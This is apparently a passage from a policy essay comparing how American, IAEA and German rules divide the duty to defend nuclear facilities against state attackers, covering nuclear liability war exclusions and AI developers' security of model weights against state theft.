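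They can also point to simple arithmetic. The hackers wrote to eight Wolf Creek employees in all. If each had a one-in-20 chance of opening the résumé, the chance that at least one would do so was

$$1 - 0.95^{8} \approx 0.34$$

or about one in three. With 100 employees it would be more than 99 percent. No amount of training will stop everyone from opening a plausible job application.

The other side replies that state hackers mostly get in through ordinary weaknesses that companies can fix. The Department of Justice's account is good evidence for this. The department says some victims had probably not installed available fixes for the security software. It also says many people at American companies opened the résumés, but firewalls blocked most of the resulting traffic, or the companies dealt with the problem before the hackers could use the passwords. This is a fairly good answer to the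 arithmetic, because a single firewall setting protects the company however many employees make the mistake.

The claim that *most* state intrusions work this way is harder to support. Investigators know only about the intrusions that somebody discovered, which are probably cruder than the rest. Companies that fix ordinary weaknesses will also push a determined state towards methods like the Havex updates. But those methods take more time and money, so a state that has to use them can attack fewer targets.

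The evidence favours a fairly demanding duty. Regulators can reasonably require a nuclear operator to install security fixes, block traffic it does not need and keep the reactor's controls off the office network, because it can do all of this without matching the FSB's skill. Expecting the operator to keep every foreign spy out of its email indefinitely would be unreasonable. The 2009 rule sets roughly these limits, although it leaves the business network largely to the company's judgment.

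The rule does much less about the route the hackers took. The NRC can make an operator test a supplier's software before using it, but it has no authority over a construction company in Michigan with a three-year-old breach. The division of responsibility between operators and the state doesn't require that company to fix its security software, even though the attack reached Wolf Creek through its email accounts.

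## Brunsbüttel and the division of duties outside the United States

Americans who went to court over attacks on nuclear sites mostly lost. Siegel failed to get an attack from Cuba considered, Public Citizen failed to get aircraft added to the design basis threat (DBT), and Mothers for Peace won a study but could not check it. A man who lived about six kilometres from the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant in northern Germany had more success. He sued in 2004 over the protection of a spent fuel store there, and in 2013 a court annulled the store's licence.

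The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises all countries on how to divide this work between operators and governments. Its advice gives neighbours no such right, but the agency expects governments to do more than American nuclear law requires of them.

### What the IAEA recommends

The agency's main text is INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, a set of non-binding recommendations from 2011 on protecting nuclear material and facilities. *Recommendations for the Ongoing Revision of IAEA NSS No. 13* (Lackner, 2025) points out that governments still treat it as more authoritative than the agency's other security guidance, and that some have written it into agreements with each other or into national regulations. The agency is revising it, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, has published proposals for strengthening it (NTI, 2026).

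Under the recommendations, the state sets the requirements for protection, using a threat assessment or a DBT. The IAEA's 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, details the process. Intelligence agencies, police, armed forces and the nuclear regulator first pool what they know about possible attackers. An authority chosen by the government then writes the DBT and has the final say on it. Operators can tell the authority what a measure would cost and what attacks they have seen.

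The state also has to set a threat level above which it, not the operator, is mainly responsible for the response, because an operator's "capabilities and/or resources" may be too small for stronger attackers. The DBT should include only attackers below that level. This is close to the NRC's reasonable-expectation standard, except that the guide treats cost as a legitimate reason to lower the DBT and calls for the clear dividing line that the NRC declined to draw in 2007.

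The larger difference concerns threats that the government has left out of the DBT. According to the guide, the government should develop measures against these threats, and its contingency plan should coordinate its response with the operator's. The operator may still have to help or limit the damage. The enemy-of-the-state rule gives the government no such duties. The NRC's 2006 meeting with military and FBI officials was roughly what the guide recommends, but the rule did not require the agency to hold it.

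Operators and governments should also plan together for attacks within the DBT. The IAEA's *Developing a Nuclear Security Contingency Plan for Nuclear Facilities* quotes the 2011 recommendation that operators' plans should counter the DBT "taking actions of the response forces into consideration". An operator can therefore count on some outside help, if the regulator checks that its plan and the government's are compatible.

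Some of the guide's advice would make American decisions harder to justify. The guide says a government should not leave an attacker out of the DBT because existing security would stop him, since the operator might later remove security that the DBT no longer required. The government may leave him out if he could not do serious harm even without that security. The NRC's 2019 decision on drones follows this advice if it relied on the strength of concrete, but not if it relied on guards. The full analysis is secret. The guide also suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months.

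The guide is vague about foreign governments. It lists terrorists, other criminals and extremists as possible attackers, but it also tells governments to consider missiles, and patient attackers who tamper with equipment before a supplier delivers it. Those descriptions fit a state better than they fit most terrorist groups. As in the NRC's 2007 rule, attackers' capabilities matter more than their labels, so a government that followed the guide would have to plan for the strongest attackers, whoever sent them.

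All of this is advice, so a government can accept responsibility for the strongest attackers and then make no plan. The guide recommends considering comments from "affected parties" before using a DBT, but does not specify whether these include people living nearby. Residents would have trouble commenting anyway, because the DBT is normally secret.

### A neighbour's claim to protection

Under the German Atomic Energy Act, a licence requires the necessary protection against disruptive acts or other interference by third parties. The same wording applies to reactors and to separate stores for spent fuel. Unlike 50.13, it contains no exception for enemies of the state.

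In November 2003 the Federal Office for Radiation Protection allowed the operator of Brunsbüttel to keep up to 80 casks of spent fuel on the site for 40 years. The casks would stand in a concrete hall with walls 1.2 metres thick, about 230 metres from the reactor. The neighbour feared that terrorists would crash an airliner into the hall or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks. His example of the second danger was a 1982 rocket attack on a reactor under construction near Lyon, which narrowly failed. An environmental activist had confessed to it in 2003.

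The higher administrative court in Schleswig dismissed his case in January 2007. It agreed that the operator had to protect the store against terrorists "until the police arrive", but thought the operator owed this duty only to the general public. The judges reasoned that terrorists want to frighten the population or coerce the state, so no particular group of neighbours could claim a right to the protection.

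Germany's Federal Administrative Court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008), overturned this decision. It identified the people at risk by where radioactive material might go, regardless of the attackers' aims. It also held that a person's risk is no smaller because others share it. A man with a one-in-100,000 chance of receiving a dangerous dose has the same chance whether he has ten neighbours or ten thousand. The same reasoning rebuts the AEC's claim that the nation as a whole shared the risk of enemy attack.

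The judges accepted that fighting terrorism is primarily the state's job, but they did not think this released the company from protecting its own dangerous facility as well as it could.

Several German lawyers and at least one other court had argued that terrorist attacks were so similar to acts of war that the Act did not cover either. The judges replied that nothing in the Act's wording or purpose suggested excluding the gravest attacks. They left open whether it covers war itself, so a German neighbour who feared bombers sent by a hostile government, the threat in *Siegel*, could not have relied on the 2008 ruling. The ruling contrasts much more directly with Hall's 2009 opinion, which let the NRC treat terrorists in an airliner like a foreign military threat.

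### May the authorities ignore an airliner?

German nuclear law requires people to accept a *residual risk*, meaning a danger so remote that, by the current state of science and technology, harm is practically ruled out. The operator argued that the scenarios the neighbour raised belonged in this category, at least as far as the neighbour's rights were concerned, because they went beyond the accidents a store's designers must plan for. Some of Germany's state governments similarly regarded precautions against such events generally as extras that an authority could demand at its discretion.

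The Bundesverwaltungsgericht disagreed, holding that an event does not become a residual risk just because it is beyond the design basis. The judges thought it would be absurd for the law to require precautions where there was merely cause for concern but make them optional against an accident that experts had clearly identified. The federal interior ministry had described a deliberate airliner crash as improbable but said it could not rule one out. On that assessment, the authorities could not treat such a crash as a residual risk.

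This did not mean that every store had to withstand being hit by an airliner. The licensing authority decides how much protection is necessary, and a court checks only whether the authority had enough data and took account of the state of science and technology. A neighbour cannot demand a thicker wall or more guards. To win, he has to describe an attack that exposes a gap in the protection, is too likely to count as residual risk, and could harm him beyond the legal limit.

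The judges sent the case back to the court in Schleswig to find out whether the risk to the neighbour was practically ruled out. They wrote that only coordinated measures by the operator and the state's security forces could provide the protection, under a joint plan based on unpublished guidelines. The authority therefore also had to be satisfied with the state's contribution before it issued a licence.

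### The Airbus that was not yet in service

On 19 June 2013 the Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht (2013), the same court that had dismissed the case in 2007, annulled the licence.

The authority had considered airliner crashes. Six days after the September 11 attacks, the environment ministry asked its advisers on the Reactor Safety Commission (RSK) what a large, fully fuelled aircraft would do to a nuclear plant. The commission then turned to fuel stores, as its *Sicherheit deutscher Zwischenlager für bestrahlte Brennelemente in Lagerbehältern* (2002) records. Germany's official list of attacks on nuclear sites, its closest equivalent to the DBT, still left out a deliberate airliner crash, but the authority commissioned a study of one for Brunsbüttel. In August 2003 the experts concluded that the hall would stay standing and that, although some debris and burning fuel would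 get in, the release would be too small to require an evacuation.

They had not studied the Airbus A380 in any detail, because it was not yet in service. The court thought they should have. Lufthansa had ordered 15 of the aircraft in December 2001, and Airbus planned to deliver some A380s from its Hamburg site, not far from Brunsbüttel. The aircraft would clearly be flying for most of the store's 40-year licence. A year earlier, in a case about the Unterweser store, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2012) had held that a licensing authority must consider foreseeable developments if it has enough data to assess them at least roughly.

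The German rule avoids the problem of prediction that defeated Siegel because it requires less foresight. An authority in 2003 had to consider an aircraft that airlines had already ordered, but it did not have to guess what weapons people would have in 2040.

The authority said it had lacked the necessary data. The neighbour produced magazine articles from the spring and summer of 2003 that described the A380's weight, engines, landing gear and fuel tanks. GRS, the expert organisation advising the authority, first asked the manufacturer for details in autumn 2005. Its expert explained that a detailed model required knowing how the aircraft's mass was distributed. The judges answered that a rough estimate would have been enough and that the authority could have asked the manufacturer earlier.

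A working group of the Reactor Safety Commission had also suggested, in one sentence, that an aircraft larger than the Airbus A340 would hit less hard because the impact would last longer and cover a larger area. That may be right about the impact, but it does not account for the fire. The A380 was about 60 percent heavier than the A340 and carried about 50 percent more fuel. At the hearing, the authority itself roughly estimated that the A380 would increase the effects of a crash 560 times.

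Even so, a GRS study from 2010 reportedly found that the dose at the nearest homes would be well below 100 millisieverts, the German guideline for evacuation. This is equal to 10 rem, or twice the ceiling the NRC staff gave for Diablo Canyon. The two statements can both be true. If the factor of 560 applies to the dose, the dose from an A340 crash must have been below

$$\frac{100}{560} \approx 0.18 \text{ millisieverts}$$

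which is very low. The store may have been safe from both aircraft all along, but results for the smaller one were a poor guide to the larger.

The court did not find that an A380 would endanger the neighbour. The neighbour did not have to prove that a proper study would have changed the decision, because it was not obvious that the decision would have been the same. The judges accepted that a later study can sometimes fill such a gap, but they did not decide whether the 2010 study had done so, because they also found other failings in the authority's work.

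The operator could fairly complain that it lost its licence partly because of an aircraft that the only study of it had found harmless. But GRS did that study more than six years after the authority issued the licence. The American aircraft impact rule is more lenient on this point, since a reactor designer does not have to redo its assessment if airliners get bigger.

The judgment had less effect in practice than in law, because nine casks were already in the hall and Germany had no permanent repository for them. In Strahlentelex's *Das Aus für die Zwischenlager ist auch das Aus für die AKW* (2015), the campaigner Dirk Seifert argued that Green ministers could use the ruling to shut down the reactors still running. The last of those reactors ran until April 2023.

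### Evidence the neighbour could not see

After the 2008 ruling, the Schleswig court asked for the documents behind the licence. The environment ministry withheld about a dozen, including the security guidelines, the list of attacks and the requirements for outdoor lighting. In September 2010 the Bundesverwaltungsgericht allowed the ministry to withhold all but two of these documents, because attackers who knew the protective measures could get around them. The other two had already become public through proceedings in other courts.

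The neighbour received some reports with passages blacked out. His side inferred from what remained that the experts had assumed only a few attackers, armed with old weapons, who would hit a cask at most twice. They wanted the authority to assume at least ten attackers with modern weapons that could fire again quickly. They calculated that such an attack could give the neighbour about 200 millisieverts at his home within a week, twice the guideline for evacuation. The authority's experts had calculated less than 100 millisieverts. An outsider could not tell which estimate was closer without seeing the assumptions.

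The plaintiff did not need classified information to make his argument about the A380. How well the hall would withstand a crash was classified, but information about the aircraft was public, and the authority admitted in court that it had not studied the A380 in detail. A court can sometimes find out whether officials examined an obvious danger without learning what they found.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht held in 2008 that secrecy could limit what a court reviewed, but did not justify denying a neighbour any review. The AEC, by contrast, had accepted secrecy in 1967 as a reason to exclude the subject altogether.

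Secrecy can also hurt different sides in different countries. At Diablo Canyon it hurt the campaigners. In Germany it could hurt the government if, as the Brunsbüttel neighbour argued, the authority has to prove that the conditions for a licence are met. The government could then lose a case it deserved to win because its evidence, though sound, was secret. When the Schleswig court asked for the 2010 study, for example, the authority refused to hand it over and sent two short notes on the results, which the neighbour dismissed as having no substance.

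### Leaving the judgment to the executive

Germany amended the Atomic Energy Act in 2021 to reserve such judgments to the executive. The 2008 ruling had already let the licensing authority decide how much risk was acceptable, but putting the principle in the statute makes it harder for a court to abandon.

In April 2024, in a case about another fuel store, the Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2024), Bavaria's higher administrative court, considered claims about armour-piercing weapons, the deliberate crash of an airliner (possibly an A380), and the deliberate crash of an armed military aircraft. The courts were therefore still hearing such claims after the amendment, including one about a weapon that normally belongs to a state.

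According to the editors' headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2024), a database of Bavarian law, judges may ask only whether the authority's assessment is arbitrary, provided its investigations are adequate and it has based the assessment on them. The executive also chooses which attacks go on the official list, and judges can review that choice only to a limited extent.

It is hard to say whether the Brunsbüttel neighbour would still win. An authority can still lose for failing to investigate, which was the court's main criticism over the A380. But the authority might now describe leaving out the largest aircraft as a choice of scenario, and a court could overturn that choice only if it had no reasonable basis.

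There is a good case for the reservation. Officials have intelligence that judges lack, and they have to compare the danger to a fuel store with dangers elsewhere. A court that demanded protection against every aircraft or weapon a neighbour could name would in effect be writing the DBT. The risk is that the officials who issue the licence also control the evidence that the store is safe, and at Brunsbüttel they overlooked an aircraft that magazines had written about.

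### How the systems compare

| | United States | IAEA guidance | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the line? | The NRC, with broad discretion | The state; an authority it appoints writes the DBT | The executive, partly in secret guidelines |
| Can neighbours challenge it? | They can challenge rules, but the courts have mostly deferred to the NRC | It gives them no right to | Yes, if they show a gap that could harm them; review is limited |
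| Must the state plan for what lies above it? | The enemy-of-the-state rule does not require it | It should, and should coordinate with the operator | State measures form part of the protection that a licence requires |
| Who pays? | The operator for its guards and barriers, taxpayers for the military | It leaves this to each state | The licence holder for protection at the site, taxpayers for the police |

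The German entry on planning needs some caution. A deliberate airliner crash was not on the official list of attacks, much as it is not in the American DBT, but the authority still had to be satisfied that the operator and the state could together protect the neighbour. That duty is stronger than any in 50.13, but it covers terrorism, and the 2008 ruling left open whether the Act requires any protection against war. Outsiders also cannot easily check the state's share of the protection, because the joint plan is secret.

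The entries on payment are simplified. German power companies paid about €24 billion into a public fund in 2017, and in return the federal government took over responsibility for storing their spent fuel. The state therefore now decides how well a storage facility must withstand an attack and also has to pay for its walls.

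## War exclusions in nuclear liability law

A nuclear plant's operator normally has to compensate anyone whose health or property a radioactive release harms, even if terrorists caused it. If a foreign army caused the release, the operator usually owes nothing. Under the enemy-of-the-state rule, the operator also does not have to defend the plant against such an attack.

### How the ordinary scheme works

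Most countries with nuclear plants base their liability laws on one of two treaties. The Paris Convention of 1960 has 16 members, mostly in western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. Under both, only the operator is liable, and victims do not have to prove it was at fault.

Victims cannot sue the manufacturer of a faulty pump, and the operator usually cannot recover its losses from that manufacturer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the treaty's official commentary, gives two reasons. Insurers can offer only a limited amount of nuclear cover, and suppliers would use up some of it if each needed their own. Victims also avoid a long wait while companies argue in court about who was at fault.

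An operator under the Paris Convention is liable for at least €700 million per incident and must hold insurance or other security for that amount. The government must cover any shortfall in the security. The usual defences do not apply, so the operator must pay even if an earthquake or a stranger's crime caused the release. According to the commentary, this is because the operator can take whatever precautions are possible, while the neighbours cannot protect themselves.

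The United States gets a similar result in a different way. State law decides who is liable, but insurance under the Price-Anderson Act covers whoever that is. After a severe release, the companies must also waive most of their defences, so that victims need not prove fault.

### The wording of the exceptions

Under Article 9 of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), a nuclear operator is not liable for damage from a nuclear incident "directly due to an act of armed conflict, hostilities, civil war ..." The IAEA's *1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997), an amended version of the original Vienna Convention, lists the same four events and requires the operator to prove that one of them directly caused the damage.

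In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act's insurance and its limits apply to "public liability", from which the U.S. Code's *§ 2014. Definitions* excludes "claims arising out of an act of war".

The two wordings could lead to different results. Suppose shelling cuts a power line 20 miles from a plant, and the reactor overheats two days later because the company had neglected its backup generators. Under the treaties, victims could argue that the release was directly due to bad maintenance. The American wording, "arising out of," is looser and would make that argument harder. The American exception also does not mention civil war or insurrection, so it may be narrower in that respect.

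The Paris commentary justifies the exception by calling armed conflict and civil war "the responsibility of the State as a whole". The AEC reasoned similarly in 1967 when it said that the nation shared the risk of enemy attack. Under the Paris commentary, an operator remains liable for terrorism, "whatever its scale", because Article 9 does not list it. In the United States, Price-Anderson insurance covers sabotage.

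Operators therefore have to pay for damage from some attacks that they do not have to repel. Guards do not have to stop an airliner, for example, but if terrorists crashed one into a reactor, the power companies and their insurers would owe compensation. Operators are unlikely to have to repel an attack that the war exclusion covers, because an attack serious enough to count as war would almost always be beyond what guards must defeat.

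### The same release from a bomb and from a missile

Suppose an attack on an American plant causes a release that does $20 billion of damage to the surrounding area. In one version terrorists set off a bomb, and in the other a foreign government fires a missile. The table uses July 2025 figures from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Who pays under the Act | Terrorist bomb | Foreign missile, if it is an act of war |
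|---|---|---|
| The plant's insurers | $500 million | Nothing |
| The owners of all 95 reactors in the national pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion | Nothing |
| The same owners, through a surcharge of up to 5 percent | About $750 million | Nothing |
| Congress | Must consider relief for the remaining $3.7 billion or so | No duty under the Act to consider relief for any of the $20 billion |

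An international fund could add up to about $57 million after the bomb, which would make little difference to the total.

The operator of the bombed plant would pay no more per reactor into the national pool than the owner of a reactor across the country. The policy for this second layer is "following form", according to *Insurance*, a page from American Nuclear Insurers, the industry's only liability insurance pool. This means that it adopts the terms of the first policy, so it would not cover claims that the first excludes.

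Taxpayers would probably also bear part of the first $500 million. ANI's policies have no terrorism exclusion because the government reinsures them under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, according to a draft report to Congress that the NRC's then chairman approved (Hanson, *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*, 2021). If an attack meets the programme's conditions, the government reimburses ANI for what it pays above a deductible.

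Victims of the bomb could expect some money quickly. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers had funds ready by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In all, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

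Victims of the missile could not rely on any of this. Their home insurance would not pay, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents, and most exclude war as well. They could sue the power company under ordinary state law, perhaps without the Act's limit on damages, since that limit applies to public liability. But they would normally have to prove negligence, and the company could answer that the enemy-of-the-state rule had excused it from protecting the plant against such an attack. Congress could still vote them money, as it could for the victims of any disaster.

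### Who decides that an attack was war?

About $16 billion of the compensation in this example depends on the meaning of "act of war", which the Price-Anderson Act does not define or give anyone the job of deciding. A dispute over whether an attack was war would presumably go to court. Congress did say who decides on another term in the same section, "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC or the Energy Department determines whether a release is one, which triggers the waiver of defences, and no court may review that decision.

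The missile in the example was an easy case because everyone knew who had fired it. Investigators may need years to learn who was responsible, as with the hackers at Wolf Creek, or may never learn, as with the drones over River Bend. Even if they trace a bomb to a foreign intelligence officer, it is unclear whether one covert act of sabotage is an act of war. Siegel cited a committee's statement that it expected the Act to cover sabotage that was not an act of war, but that does not settle how a court should classify sabotage by someone a government sent.

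The companies would have a strong financial reason to call the attack war. The president might also call it war to justify a military response. A presidential speech would not bind a court, but the companies' lawyers would quote it. If the court agreed that the attack was war, the people living near the plant would bear the loss.

The NRC's capability test would not help here, because a terrorist and a soldier can use identical bombs. Courts have more time than guards to find out who was responsible, but evacuated families need money long before a trial ends.

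### What victims in Ukraine could claim

The drone that hit the Chernobyl shelter in 2025 did not raise radiation levels outside, so neighbours had no radiation damage to claim for. A strike on one of Ukraine's working plants could be far worse. In peacetime, the operator would owe up to 150 million special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or roughly $200 million. Luhaibi, Bentria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exceptional Compensation for Nuclear Damage* that the operator would owe nothing in an armed conflict.

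Luhaibi and colleagues argue that the Ukrainian state would then have to compensate the victims instead, as part of its general duty to protect people. The legal basis for this looks weak, though it may be a good moral argument. Under the Paris Convention, the government guarantees claims "established against the operator", so if the operator is not liable, there is nothing to guarantee. Ukraine belongs to the Vienna Convention, whose guarantee likewise covers shortfalls in insurance. The Ukrainian provision they cite deals with an operator that has too few assets to pay what it owes, not one that owes nothing.

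At the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant, the cause of an accident could be hard to classify. If exhausted staff made a mistake, victims could argue that human error caused the release, and the operator could argue that the staff would not have been working in those conditions without the war. Whether the operator was liable would depend on how a court interpreted the word "directly" in the treaty.

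Russia is the most obvious party to pay. The liability treaties leave governments' responsibility to each other untouched, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes of the Paris Convention, and the laws of war restrict attacks on nuclear power stations. Ukraine could therefore demand reparations. An individual Ukrainian would find it much harder to sue, because governments are immune from most claims in other countries' courts. Since 2024 people have been able to submit claims to a Register of Damage in The Hague, and in December 2025 a group of mostly European governments signed a convention to create a commission that would assess them. Neither the register nor the convention provided money to pay the claims, so a victim might win an award and still have to wait for a peace settlement or a decision about Russia's frozen assets.

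Shipowners using Ukraine's ports and some foreign investors can buy insurance against war damage, often with governments or development banks carrying part of the risk. But these policies pay the owner of the ship or factory, not people harmed by radiation from a reactor. In October 2025 Ukraine approved new rules for a pool of insurers that jointly cover nuclear operators' liability. The pool may make payment after an ordinary accident more reliable, but it is little use in war, when the operator has no liability to insure.

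### Is the exclusion justified?

An operator's lack of control over war cannot explain why war alone should be excluded, although defenders of the exclusion often cite it. The ordinary scheme makes operators pay without fault. They cannot control an earthquake or stop a hijacked airliner either, and under the Paris Convention they have to pay for earthquake damage.

Insurability is a better reason for excluding war. Nuclear insurers already have very little data and, according to the draft NRC report, set premiums mainly by judgment. War is harder to insure because an enemy can attack many plants at once. ANI's average premium per site was about $1.5 million in 2025, or roughly $80 million a year for 55 plants. Attacks on three of them could cost it $1.5 billion, about 18 years of premiums.

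The national pool has the same weakness. It works because the owners of 94 undamaged reactors can help pay for an accident at one. In a war, some of those owners might have lost their reactors, and the rest might have shut theirs down for safety.

Insurers reacted to this danger after September 11, 2001, even though the attackers were terrorists. ANI replaced the separate limit for each site with one limit for the whole industry. At today's figures, that change would cut its maximum exposure for 55 plants from $27.5 billion to $500 million. ANI restored the separate limits once the government agreed to reinsure terrorism.

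That episode supports the insurers, but it also shows that the government can make such a risk insurable by taking on the largest losses. The insurability argument is a good reason not to make power companies buy war cover on the private market, but it does not justify leaving victims without an assured source of money. Supporters of Price-Anderson defend it because it assures victims of compensation that might otherwise come late or not at all (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and war victims need that assurance as much as anyone else.

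Some legal scholars oppose any duty on the state to compensate nuclear victims, because explosives factories and gas plants are dangerous too and governments do not promise to compensate people who live near them. They would leave aid to the government's discretion, or tax the nuclear industry to fund it. Their objection has some force in war, when a government might have to explain why it was paying people near a bombed reactor in full and people below a bombed dam much less. But this disparity is as much a reason to cover both groups, or to decide in advance how much each should get, as it is to promise nothing.

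### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 the US Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065 and twice amended the section that contains the war exclusion, but it did not change the exclusion's wording.

Congress has been more active on terrorism. On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend the reinsurance programme through 2034, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA, 2026). The programme has never had to pay a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026). Senators offered their version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If the programme lapsed, ANI would probably return to a single limit for the whole industry, and victims of several terrorist attacks would have to share it.

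Luhaibi and colleagues propose doubling Ukraine's limit on operator liability to 300 million special drawing rights and creating compensation funds or requiring operators to join a pool. The higher limit would not help war victims, because the operator would be exempt from liability for their losses. A fund could help them, but only if its rules let it pay when no operator is liable.

Their advice to Saudi Arabia, which is still developing its nuclear law, comes closer to solving the problem. They want the law to make the state liable whenever war exempts the operator, and to name the ministry or agency that would pay. When negotiators revised the Vienna Convention in 1997, they considered making states liable in place of operators in exceptional cases, but did not adopt the idea.

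## AI developers and state-level attackers

A foreign government has to damage something to do harm at a nuclear plant, but it can steal an American company's most advanced AI model just by copying it. The valuable part is the *model weights*, the billions of numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model or retrain it to drop the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

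The NRC's separate design basis threat for the theft of nuclear material is in some ways a closer comparison for AI companies than the one for sabotage. But AI companies face the same question the AEC faced in 1967, whether anyone can expect a private company to hold off a foreign state. Since 2023 they have given several different answers.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, published *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's company, they identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. They then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should stop.

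| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
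| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels rank attackers by capability, as the DBT does, but they also account for how much effort an attacker makes. A state agency may be an SL4 attacker in its routine work and an SL5 attacker once its government decides it must have a particular company's model.

The RAND report judged that no company could reach the top level yet. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* cites the report's judgment that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community. Many of the report's recommendations were more ordinary, such as keeping the weights on fewer machines and limiting who can read them. Even these took time to adopt, and in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker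 said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

Others have since started to work out what SL5 would involve. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in March and updated in June, lists 43 controls and aims for security against nation states by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan for them years ahead. Deinken similarly argued in the 1970s that designers could add protection to reactors cheaply only before construction started. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

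The know-how behind a model is also worth stealing, and a company could lose much of it even if it guarded its weights perfectly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to this know-how, which a spy might pick up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

### Anthropic's exclusion of states in 2025

Anthropic published a voluntary security and safety policy in September 2023. More dangerous models had to be protected to a higher *AI Safety Level* (ASL). In the first version, Anthropic promised strong defence against non-state attackers and some defence against states at ASL-3.

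Later versions narrowed the promise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-3 security had to protect the weights from terrorists, organised criminals, corporate spies and most employees. It also had to stop government hackers who used broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic left out three groups:

- government programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, for instance with new methods of attack or by recruiting an employee
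- about ten non-state groups that had a state's resources or backing and could develop new methods of attack
- employees who had access to the systems that process the weights, or could request it

This is the closest parallel in AI to 50.13, since it relieves a company of the duty to defend against a determined foreign state. Its boundary is closer to the NRC's later reading than to the 1967 text, because it depends partly on the attacker's method. Anthropic's duty would probably cover a Russian officer who sent the same fake résumé to hundreds of companies, but it would not cover the same officer if he used an unknown software flaw to get into Anthropic alone.

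Anthropic's reason for the exclusion was different from the AEC's. The company expected tests to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. A government with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model that helps people with a science degree make a weapon. The IAEA accepts this kind of reason for leaving an attacker out of a DBT, and the NRC gave a similar one for leaving out drones.

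The exclusion was also temporary in principle, because ASL-4 security was meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 once a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. By contrast, 50.13 applies to every reactor, however much damage an attack could do.

The argument holds for a government's own use of a model it has stolen. But the government could give the weights to a militia, or someone else could steal them from it, and the new holders might gain a great deal from them.

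Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders on 14 May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic explained that the danger from such a model came from large numbers of people using it without safeguards, and that they were more likely to do so through a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, than by stealing the weights. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they would not affect the risk much.

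The first of these points does not cover a thief who puts the weights online, where large numbers of people could use them. The second is hard to accept when one person could carry out the theft. The NRC requires nuclear operators to plan for attackers with inside help, and an intelligence service would most want to recruit the people with access to the most sensitive equipment.

### From a promise to a recommendation

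Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protection in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, includes state attackers in the second group, which covers AI that could automate the work of large teams of top researchers in important fields. Anthropic recommends that developers of these models make a strong case that no attackers, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing them. It thinks this would probably require security roughly at SL4.

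In its own, more modest plan, Anthropic promises research projects on unusual ways to resist the world's best-resourced attackers, but does not promise that they will succeed. It had started the projects by April 2026, according to the plan's version history. For AI that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic again recommends about SL4 to the industry, but commits itself only to protection at least as strong as ASL-3.

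A developer that followed Anthropic's advice and reached SL4 might still lose its model to a government that badly wanted it. SL4 should stop most of a leading intelligence agency's routine operations, but SL5 is the level meant to stop the agency's few most important ones.

Anthropic has made some binding promises that depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads the field in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make such a case, it will match them or wait. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Neither promise would apply in the situation that seems most likely, where several companies are close together and some of them are careless.

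The policy also makes the attacker's identity matter again, because Anthropic would base the level of security on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. It thinks those inside one need not treat each other as threats. This could save money and encourage governments to join. But a country could honour every safety rule and still spy on its partners, as countries that sign trade agreements do.

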